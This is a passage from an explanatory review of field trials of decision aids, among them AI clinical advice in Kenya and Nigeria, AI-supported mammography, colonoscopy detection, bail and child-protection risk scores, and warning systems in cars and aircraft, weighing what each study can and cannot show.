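| Clinic B | 32 of 800 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,200 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) | 102 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but failures are more common with it overall because most of the patients treated with the tool come from clinic B, which has a higher failure rate. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

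The mix was very uneven in the real trial too. The Pipeline clinic supplied 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, while Zimmerman supplied 401 without it and 1,088 with it. Such gaps arise easily when a trial randomises about six clinicians per clinic instead of thousands of patients. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw figures make the tool look worse than it is. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal or list the failures at each clinic, so this explanation is likely but unproven. Differences between individual clinicians could have the same effect.

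The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is easy to overstate. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and noted that it was not statistically significant. The 23% is a decrease in the adjusted odds of failure, while the actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool. The statistical model's estimates also favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them, so these are not 14 independent confirmations.

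Some features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. It began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool. Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side and could exchange ideas.

### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

The six family doctors also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red flags. They rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 72% of cases, the reviewers thought the clinician's response to the advice was not justified.

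This suggests that the tool had much less effect than it could have because clinicians didn't act on good advice. In the earlier study, coaching had reduced the number of unresolved red flags, but the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The reviewers may have been too harsh, though, because they had only the record. The clinician could see the patient and might have known, for example, that the patient couldn't afford a second drug. One clinician in the earlier study complained that the tool kept flagging injections red even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting everything.

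### Why better notes may not change the next two weeks

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the family doctors rated notes higher when the clinician had the tool. With the tool, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as great for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Part of this improvement may be in the writing, because clinicians could copy the model's text into the record. The trial found no clear improvement in more specific measures, such as the correct use of antibiotics for fever or the treatment of high blood pressure, but these covered far fewer patients.

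Better care might not change how patients are doing after 14 days, because many people who visit a primary care clinic have illnesses that pass without treatment. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's investigators, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, the patient still recovers and counts as a success in the trial.

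The tool's effect on treatment failures could be small. The reduction that Korom and colleagues found amounts to about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 50 of those errors leads to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 visits. The trial's estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000, with a margin of error from 13 fewer to one more. The investigators had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

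Other benefits may appear after more than 14 days. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. After a yellow flag marked his fast heart rate, Njeri listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist found a heart defect. Njeri says the boy would have gone home without the flag. His cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, so a trial like this one might have counted the visit as a success even though the defect was missed.

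A tool that improves notes may therefore help some patients a great deal, or it may mainly improve the paperwork. To find out which, researchers need a way to judge the care itself.

### Doctors who saw the same patients

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found such a way at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model, and wrote a revised plan. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient separately and provided the treatment. The doctor later compared both plans with what the patient had needed, without being told which plan came first. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

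The trial compared two plans for the same patient and randomised the order in which the doctor read them. It did not randomise patients to care with or without the model. Comparing plans for the same patient removes differences between patients, but nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so the trial can't show whether the comments would have changed anyone's recovery.

Across 660 visits, the 21 health workers revised their prescriptions in 54% of cases, their diagnoses in 41% and their tests in 33%. But the doctors who had seen the patients noticed little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the comments reduced this by 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error ranging from a decrease of about four points to an increase of two. The share of plans that lacked a needed drug fell by 2.5 points, while the number of useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100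 patients.

The laboratory results were no more encouraging. After reading the comments, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and found one case of each. The share of patients who got the wrong treatment for one of the three conditions hardly changed.

Three academic doctors reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients using only the records, with two doctors assigned to each patient. The table compares their judgements with those of the doctors who had seen those patients.

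| Share of plans with | Academic doctors, before and after comments | Doctors who saw the patient, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63%, 48% | 93%, 90% |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50%, 38% | 91%, 86% |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20%, 12% | 47%, 41% |

The academic doctors saw clear improvements, but those in the right-hand column could all be due to chance. Much of the disagreement seems to concern high blood pressure, which the model often prompted health workers to treat. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, but the doctors at the clinic may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The 59 cases were unusual, because the researchers chose ones with a high risk of harm or a large change between the two plans.

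The clinic's doctors failed to order a test for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia, so a plan that resembled theirs was not necessarily good. Still, the Kenyan reviewers also worked from records alone, and the Nigerian results are a reason to suspect that the Kenyan figures overstate the improvement in care.

The health workers were also poor at picking out the useful recommendations. The model recommended 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's and 35% would have taken it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer, only slightly above the 53% expected if they had chosen at random. Even when people make their own decision first, they need enough knowledge to evaluate the feedback.

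### What users think and what the trials measure

The health workers in Nigeria were far more enthusiastic than the doctors who checked their plans. They said the comments had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and all 19 who answered a final survey wanted to keep using the model. In Kenya, all the clinicians with AI Consult who answered a survey said it improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. About a third of the clinicians with the tool did not answer, and they may have been less impressed.

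Users can be sincerely wrong about this. Njeri will remember the baby with the heart defect, but no clinician can see how the same patients would have done without the tool. Health workers who can't tell good advice from bad will also tend to find all of it helpful. The health workers reported errors by the model in only 0.5% of visits, although more than half later agreed that the model sometimes made errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect they reported so few because each report meant extra writing.

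Patients' opinions can mislead in the same way. In the first Kenyan study, 7.9% of patients whose clinicians prescribed inappropriate drugs later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. Some patients were probably content because they got the drugs they expected.

Opinions can also be too negative, as when drivers in the lunar rover simulator dismissed a predictive display that reduced their errors. Users' opinions are more reliable on problems they can observe directly. The Kenyan clinicians, for example, pointed out slow responses, too many prompts, and recommendations for drugs that local clinics did not have.

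### Feedback during resuscitation

A rescuer giving chest compressions gets tired and may press too lightly without noticing. Feedback devices measure how deep and fast the compressions are and whether the chest rises fully between them. *Application of Technology in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation, a Narrative Review* describes devices ranging from metronomes, the simplest, to defibrillators that show the measurements on a screen and give spoken prompts. The portable Cardio First Angel lies on the patient's chest and clicks when a compression is deep enough and the chest has fully risen again. None of these devices needs machine learning, because the target is known and sensors can measure the rescuer's movements directly.

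Such devices improve the compressions, but it is less certain that they save lives. *The effect of audiovisual feedback of monitor/defibrillators* cites two randomised trials in which the Cardio First Angel increased survival among patients whose hearts had stopped in hospital, and a pooled analysis with conflicting results, in which the effect depended on the type of device. Gambolò, Di Fronzo and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Different Feedback Devices in the Survival of Patients*, also call the clinical impact uncertain. Only about 9% to 10% of people whose hearts stop outside hospital survive, according to *Simulation-based feedback systems in cardiopulmonary resuscitation training*, a review of these devices in training. Survival also depends on things these devices can't change, such as how soon help arrives.

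AI coaching for trainee surgeons applies the same principle to a harder task. For example, software on a simulator might alert a trainee when an instrument is pressing too hard on the tissue. If the same software also scores the final test, a higher score may show only that the trainee has learned what the software measures. In a fairer test, surgeons would judge the trainees' operations without knowing who had received the coaching.

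### Reports on past work

Hospitals have long given clinicians feedback on their past work, a practice called "audit and feedback". Someone measures how often a clinician follows a standard, such as ordering the right test, and tells them the result. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, the 2026 update of a systematic review, covers 292 randomised studies published up to June 2020. Most of the feedback went to doctors, and usually concerned prescribing or tests.

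On average, feedback increased the share of cases in which clinicians did what the standard recommends by 6.2 percentage points (confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). For example, if 50 of 100 patients received the recommended drug before, about 56 would receive it afterwards. The median improvement was smaller, at 2.7 points, and a quarter of the results showed no improvement. All of these results measure what clinicians did, not how patients fared. In many studies, clinicians also received training or reminders, which may account for part of the gain.

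Feedback tended to work better when clinicians had more room to improve and when it did the following:

- measured the individual and not the team
- compared the person with top performers or a set target
- involved a respected colleague whom the person already knew
- came with a specific plan for what to change.

Comparing people with the average of their colleagues made no clear difference to how well feedback worked. Unexpectedly, repeated feedback had smaller effects than feedback given once. Cochrane calls for further research to confirm these patterns, since most of them come from comparing different studies. Researchers might, for instance, have chosen repeated feedback for habits that were harder to change.

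Penda's coaching had several of the features on this list. Clinicians received their own rate of unresolved red flags and their rank among colleagues, and a respected colleague in each clinic helped them improve. The coaching added audit and feedback to a tool that already gave feedback during the visit, and it may explain part of the fall in errors that Korom and colleagues found. A trial that gave every clinician AI Consult but only half the coaching could show how much each contributes.

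## Field trials of suggestions in screening, courts and child protection

Field trials give suggestions to professionals who are deciding about real patients, defendants and families, whereas a wrong answer in the laboratory experiments harmed nobody.

The examples here come from breast screening, colonoscopy, bail hearings and child protection. In breast screening, the software also assigned some scans to two readers and others to only one, a use that isn't among the five patterns.

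### How the MASAI trial sorted and marked scans

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI-supported reading worked:

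1. The software gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans get each score.
2. Scans that score 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, and those that score 10 go to two.
3. On scans that score 8 or more, the software also marks suspicious areas and rates each one from 1 to 98.
4. The radiologist can see the overall score from the start, but reads the scan with the marks hidden and turns them on at the end.
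5. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her for further tests, or refers a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. Radiologists had instructions to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

| | Reading with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
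| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Reading with AI found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not yet grown into the surrounding tissue. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

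The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, so they may have read more carefully when they were using the new system. Before each session they rolled a die to choose which group's scans to read, which stopped them from picking the easier ones. Nearly all of them had more than five years' experience, so the result may not hold for beginners, who followed wrong suggestions more often in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

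### Cancers that appeared between screenings

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers doesn't always help patients. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

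The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the difference could easily be due to chance. Interval cancers with worse prospects were also less common with AI. For example, 38 were larger than two centimetres or had spread into nearby tissue, compared with 48 under double reading, but these numbers are small.

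Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, but the underlying numbers make the benefit less clear. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (about 82 with AI and 93 without). The two groups were randomly chosen and nearly equal in size, so about the same number of women in each should have had cancer. Unless the difference is due to chance, most of the additional cancers would otherwise not have come to light within two years.

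Radiologists would have found some of these cancers at the next screening, perhaps at a later stage, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused symptoms, and in those cases the women had treatment they did not need. Every additional cancer found, dangerous or not, raises the sensitivity figure, so the figure doesn't show how many were of each kind.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the small, invasive cancers as a sign of real benefit. Hernström and colleagues also found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. However, only 21 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of types other than luminal A, the type that usually has the best outlook. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening round would suggest that AI mostly found dangerous cancers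 sooner.

### Separating the sorting from the marks

Sorting explains nearly all of the saved work. If 90 of every 100 scans get one reading and the other ten get two, radiologists do 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer. The reduction in the trial was 44.2%. Marks can make a reading faster or slower, but they don't change how many readings a scan gets.

Sorting alone is unlikely to explain the additional cancers detected, since removing the second reader from nine scans in ten would tend to cause more misses. The marks may have drawn radiologists' attention to cancers they had overlooked. The visible score may also have helped, because radiologists may look harder when a score of 10 tells them that cancer is much more likely than usual. The instruction to recall the top 1% could also have led to more detections. MASAI tested all of these together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

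The visible score could also do harm, because a radiologist who sees a score of 2 may read less carefully, and there is no second reader or mark to catch a mistake. Interval cancers did not become more common, which suggests that this did not happen often.

Other studies have tested parts of the combination. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, describes an experiment in which radiologists read scans with and without AI, but the AI did not sort the scans. With AI, sensitivity rose from 83% to 86%, and the share of healthy cases that radiologists correctly cleared rose from 77% to 79%. Reading time was about the same, at 146 seconds without AI and 149 seconds with it. This suggests that marks and scores can help even when the AI does not sort scans, though reading test cases differs from reading thousands of scans of mostly healthy women.

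AI can also find cancers without influencing how radiologists read scans. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. Dembrower and colleagues, who ran the study, found that this worked better than conventional reading. The AI can't mislead the radiologists during their initial reading because they don't see its result, but this design adds work, whereas MASAI reduced it.

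Sorting patients by AI score can also determine who gets a better test. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports a randomised trial of women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared. Researchers invited those with the highest 6.9% of AI scores and offered half of those who agreed an MRI scan, which can show cancers that a mammogram misses. They used the score only to direct scarce MRI scans to the women most likely to benefit, not to suggest a diagnosis.

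To separate the effects of sorting and marks, a trial would need four groups: sorting only, marks only, both and neither. At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial did not go as far as Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI.

### Boxes around possible polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, small growths on its lining. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer over many years. Detection software analyses the video as it arrives and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor looks more closely and decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. The box has to appear while the spot is still in view, so the doctor, unlike the radiologists in MASAI, can't finish an independent reading first.

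*Augmentation or erosion* counts colonoscopy and breast screening as the two areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors find abnormalities in images. In colonoscopy, pooled randomised trials generally show that doctors find at least one adenoma in more patients when they use AI. But most of the additional adenomas are small, and the evidence that AI helps doctors find more large or advanced ones is much weaker. Doctors using AI also remove more polyps that turn out to be harmless.

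Suppose doctors find an adenoma in 35 of 100 patients without the software and 43 with it. If each of the eight additional patients has a single adenoma a few millimetres wide, the detection rate has risen by almost a quarter, but doctors have found no more patients with large adenomas. Few small adenomas become cancer, and every removal takes time and carries a slight risk of bleeding. The detection rate is a process measure, so researchers would have to follow patients for years to learn whether the software prevents cancer. A separate question is whether doctors lose some of their own skill at spotting polyps after using the software for a long time.

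### A risk score at bail hearings

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home on a promise to return to court, called a signature bond, or must first deposit money, called cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave the judge a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of the hearings.

The assessment uses the defendant's age and criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these ratings with local policy and recommends a signature bond or cash bail. Both formulas are fixed and much simpler than the image-reading software in MASAI.

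*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The table is calculated from the paper's counts. For hearings without the score, the researchers worked out the recommendation but the judge did not see it.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |
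| Cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

The recommendation influenced who had to pay bail but hardly changed how many people did. Even with the score, the judge departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. If a defendant can't pay bail and stays in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court or committed a crime after release. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe. Counting the crimes of released defendants isn't enough, since the count would be zero for a judge who jailed everybody.

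Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to avoid part of the problem. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and the same unknown number in each group, N, would commit a crime if released on a signature bond. The judge sets cash bail for 25 people in each group.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and committed a crime | 20 | 17 |
| Bail for someone who would have committed a crime | N − 20 | N − 17 |
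| Bail for someone who would not have | 45 − N | 42 − N |
| Total errors (first and third rows) | 65 − N | 59 − N |

N is unknown, so the number of errors the judge made in either group is unknown too. But random assignment makes N about equal in the two groups, so the difference is six errors whatever N is. In the real trial, the method showed no significant difference in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

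The researchers also wanted to know how well the formula would do alone, although no court had let it decide. In 159 cases the formula recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail, so nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers could therefore calculate only a range for the formula's performance, from the worst possible case to the best.

The range was narrow enough to show that the formula alone would impose more unnecessary bail than the judge. The formula recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge set it for about 25%. The language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

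Whether a harsher rule is worse depends partly on how bad one considers unnecessary bail compared with a missed court date. The judge clearly did better than the formula only if one unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. With less weight on unnecessary bail, it was unclear which was better. But the formula was never clearly better, even when the researchers treated one missed date as a hundred times worse than one unnecessary bail order.

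### Why the bail score did not change outcomes

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), confirmed that the score changed decisions but did not significantly change later outcomes. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

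Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The first is that the score was poor at separating defendants by risk, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. The second is that bail itself has little effect. The team estimates that the bail decision changes whether a person offends for only about 5% of defendants. If so, even an excellent score could hardly reduce crime. It could still spare people unnecessary bail, but only if judges set bail less often, and in the interim data they did not.

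*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a study of child protection, points out that the published analysis of the bail trial evaluates a single judge. That judge heard cases both with and without the score, so habits from one group of cases may have affected decisions in the other. The original researchers tested for this and found no sign of it, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

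The county planned to provide the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the trial's final report (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre (2026) concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

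### A risk score for reports of child abuse

Child protection workers face a similar choice with even less information. They have to decide within minutes whether to send an investigator when somebody reports that a child may be in danger. Grimon and Mills tested a risk score for this decision in a large Colorado county, with 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022.

In this county, teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and they send an investigator in about 30% of cases. For a random half of the families, the team could also look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score reflects the predicted chance that the agency will take the child into foster care within two years, which is under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20.

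The software was trained on about 500,000 earlier cases in which someone had reported concerns about a child. It calculates a score from the family's past contact with the agency and other records, but not from the new allegation. The team hears the full account of the call, looks up the score, and then discusses the case until everyone agrees. Managers encouraged workers to use the score but did not require it, and the notes show that teams recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

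### Effects on injuries

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's own judgements. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about three fewer per 100 children. The published standard error gives a wide 95% confidence interval, from 43% fewer visits to 2% more.

The main result uses an index that combines injuries with five other kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as those involving drugs or avoidable emergencies. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score, a difference that would arise by chance slightly less than 5% of the time if the score had no effect. Grimon and Mills chose the six components before the trial but not the index itself, which weakens this evidence somewhat. However, all six kinds of visit were less common with the score, and several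 other ways of combining them gave similar results.

The benefit seems to have been greatest for the children who suffered most. Without the score, 1.5% of children were among the most harmed 1% of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6% with it. That is about 20 children, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. The score made no clear difference to later reports about the same children or to how many went into foster care, though the trial was too small to detect even fairly large changes in foster care placements.

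### Following the score or redirecting attention

The share of families that the teams investigated stayed the same overall, and it hardly depended on the score in either group. One possible reason is that a child with a long history may get a high score even when the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse. Also, 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation within the past year, so another visit to them might have added little.

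The teams nevertheless seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Children the teams decided not to investigate also suffered less harm afterwards, though that difference was less certain. Investigators did not see the score, so it is unlikely to have made them look harder for injuries.

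Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' discussion notes. Teams that had the score more often mentioned siblings or custody, and more often used words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Each increase was about four percentage points. The researchers think the score saved workers some of the work of piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. In this account, the score was useful mainly for directing attention, as a good display would, and not as an instruction about what to do.

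The pattern of benefits fits this explanation, since almost all of the reduction in harm was among complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes or a discussion of at least 15 minutes. But the changes in wording were small, and the explanation remains partly a guess. Seeing any number on the screen might have reminded the team to think about family history, and the trial had no group that saw a meaningless number to test this.

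The score also seems to have reduced some unequal treatment. Among children with below-average risk scores, teams that didn't see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Teams that saw it investigated both groups at similar rates. However, the sample included only about 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. State law would not have allowed this, so they had to make assumptions, and they chose ones that favoured the score. Teams with the score still did slightly better than the score alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Using the score alone would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families. The trial therefore makes complementarity plausible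 but doesn't prove it.

### Feedback, time and private information

The four settings differ in how professionals learn about their errors, how long they have, and what they know that the software does not.

| | How errors come to light | Time to decide | What the professional knows and the software lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Tests on recalled women; missed cancers may appear years later | About two and a half minutes in one experiment | Symptoms that the woman reports |
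| Colonoscopy | Laboratory tests on removed polyps; missed ones stay hidden | Seconds, while the spot is in view | Little, though the doctor steers the camera |
| Bail hearings | New arrests and missed court dates, but only for released people | One hearing | What the defendant and lawyers say |
| Child protection | Investigators' findings; for other families, only a new report | Under 15 minutes in most cases | The new allegation |

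Feedback is one-sided in all four. A radiologist soon learns that a recalled woman was healthy, but may never hear about a cancer that appears elsewhere two years later. Judges, by contrast, can learn that a release went wrong but not that a detention was needless. Professionals who learn about only one kind of error may become too careful to avoid it. Suggestions could correct this if the software learned from both kinds, but software that learns from past decisions can have the same gap in its data.

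AI support can save time without shortening each case. In the MASAI trial, it cut the number of readings. The child protection teams talked for about as long as before, but seem to have used the time differently. Grimon and Mills report that a trial of a similar tool by Fitzpatrick and colleagues found slightly shorter discussions, but could not show whether children were safer. In colonoscopy, the software can add work, because the doctor has to inspect each box it draws and remove more polyps.

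The child protection score added to what workers knew, as a useful suggestion should according to the theory of advice. Workers could have looked up nearly everything the software used, but they had only minutes, so a summary of available records could still be new to them in practice. Private information isn't enough to produce a gain, because the judge also had it and did no better with the score. It doesn't seem to be necessary either, since radiologists in MASAI found more cancers with the AI's help even though both looked at the same scans.

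As with the hospital warnings, the difference may depend more on what the decision can change. Treatment can stop a cancer that a radiologist finds early, and an investigator can protect a child from further injury, but bail seems to change few defendants' behaviour.

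## Warnings observed in everyday use in cars, aircraft and hospitals

Most trials last a year or two and cover a handful of workplaces. A warning in everyday use can reach millions of people, so researchers can count accidents too rare to show up in a trial and see what people do when nobody trains or reminds them.

The drawback of studying warnings in everyday use is that nobody assigned them at random. Drivers who pay extra for a collision warning may be more careful than those who don't, and a hospital that installs an alert may hire more nurses in the same year. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as drivers' ages.

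### Warning the driver or braking for the driver

A forward-collision warning uses radar or a camera to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before a collision. Suppose the warning sounds when a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) is 30 metres from a stopped car, which leaves two seconds. If the driver reacts in one second, 15 metres remain, which is just enough to stop with hard braking on a dry road. If the driver takes a second and a half, only 7.5 metres remain and the cars collide. Automatic emergency braking uses the same measurements but applies the brakes itself, so it doesn't lose the time the driver needs to react.

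Cicchino (2017), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared collision warnings with automatic braking in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates*. The study used police-reported crashes in 22 American states to compare cars that had these optional systems with cars of the same models that did not. PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US government pool their data, published a larger study of 47 million vehicles in 2022. The table shows how much less often equipped cars ran into the vehicle in front.

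| | Warning only | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, all such crashes | 27% | 50% |
| Cicchino, crashes with injuries | 20% | 56% |
| PARTS, all such crashes | 16% | 49% |
| PARTS, crashes with injuries | 19% | 53% |

In 2025 PARTS extended its study to 98 million vehicles. Automatic braking reduced these crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023, so the technology seems to have improved.

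PARTS had no data on how far each car had travelled, so it used crashes in which a car was hit from behind as a stand-in for time on the road. Suppose cars without the system hit the vehicle in front 1,000 times and are hit from behind 1,000 times, while equipped cars hit the vehicle in front 500 times and are hit from behind 1,000 times. The ratio of front to rear crashes falls from 1 to 0.5, a reduction of 50%. This method works only if the system doesn't affect how often a car is hit from behind. If sudden automatic braking raised the number of rear crashes among equipped cars to 1,100, the ratio would be about 0.45 and the reduction would look like about 55%.

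Both studies give good evidence that automatic braking adds a lot to a warning, but they can't show how much a warning still contributes once the car can brake for itself. Automatic braking might have prevented many of the 27 in every 100 crashes that a warning alone prevented, as well as the additional 23 prevented when cars had both systems. Cicchino found that a system that braked automatically at low speeds, without warning the driver first, reduced these crashes by 43%. The cars with only a warning were also partly different models from those with both systems, and their warnings may have come earlier or later.

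### Lane warnings that drivers switch off

A lane-departure warning sounds an alert or vibrates the seat or steering wheel when a car drifts over a lane marking without signalling. In *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates*, Cicchino (2018) found that cars with the warning had 18% fewer crashes of the kinds it is meant to prevent. The reduction was 11% after adjusting for drivers' age, sex and similar characteristics. More than a third of the apparent benefit was due to these differences between drivers, and other differences not shown in the insurance records could account for more.

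Lane systems have a smaller benefit than collision warnings, partly because many drivers turn them off. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018), in *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?*, checked the settings of cars at dealers for servicing. Forward-collision warnings were on in 93% of the cars that had them, but lane systems were on in only 51%. A driver who changes lanes without signalling or cuts a bend gets a warning each time, though nothing is wrong. In a later survey by the institute, lane systems were on in 87% of cars. Many of the newer systems steer the car back instead of only sounding an alarm.

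The crash studies record whether a car has the system, not whether it is on. If half the drivers had turned it off, an 11% reduction across all equipped cars would mean a reduction of about 22% for those who left it on, provided the two groups drive equally well. But drivers who often drift get the most warnings and may be the most likely to turn them off. Some drivers also can't respond to a warning. The institute found that about a third of drivers who crashed after drifting out of their lane were asleep or otherwise incapacitated.

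### Terrain warnings in aircraft

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into a mountain or the ground because they don't know where they are or how low they're flying. The first warning systems, which American airlines had to install in the mid-1970s, mainly measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so they gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. They also had to stay silent when the wheels and flaps were down for landing, because the aircraft is supposed to get closer to the ground then.

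Terrain awareness and warning systems, which came into service in 1996, add a map:

1. The computer takes the aircraft's position, altitude, speed and direction, usually with the help of satellite navigation.
2. It projects the flight path forward and compares it with a stored map of terrain heights.
3. If the path comes too close to the terrain within roughly a minute, a voice warns of terrain and the area turns yellow on the pilots' map.
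4. If the pilots don't respond and the danger is about half a minute away, the area turns red and the voice tells them to pull up.
5. The computer also compares the aircraft's height with the distance to the nearest runway, so it can warn of a descent that starts too early.

At 250 knots, an aircraft covers nearly eight kilometres in a minute, which is far enough to climb over most obstacles. The terrain warning system combines a warning with a predictive display, so the pilots can see high ground on the map long before any alarm. The system also shows them how to respond. The right response is nearly always to climb, so the crew can act without first finding the cause, which a nurse has to do after a ward alert.

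An often-quoted industry estimate is that large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal crashes of this kind a year before the first warning systems and about two a year by the mid-1970s. Such crashes remained a leading cause of airliner deaths for another two decades. In 1992, three Airbus airliners flew into high ground, one in France and two in Nepal, killing 367 people. From March 2005, American rules required the map-based system in nearly all turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats, and international rules added similar requirements. These crashes have since become rare among large airliners, and loss of control has replaced them as the leading cause of death.

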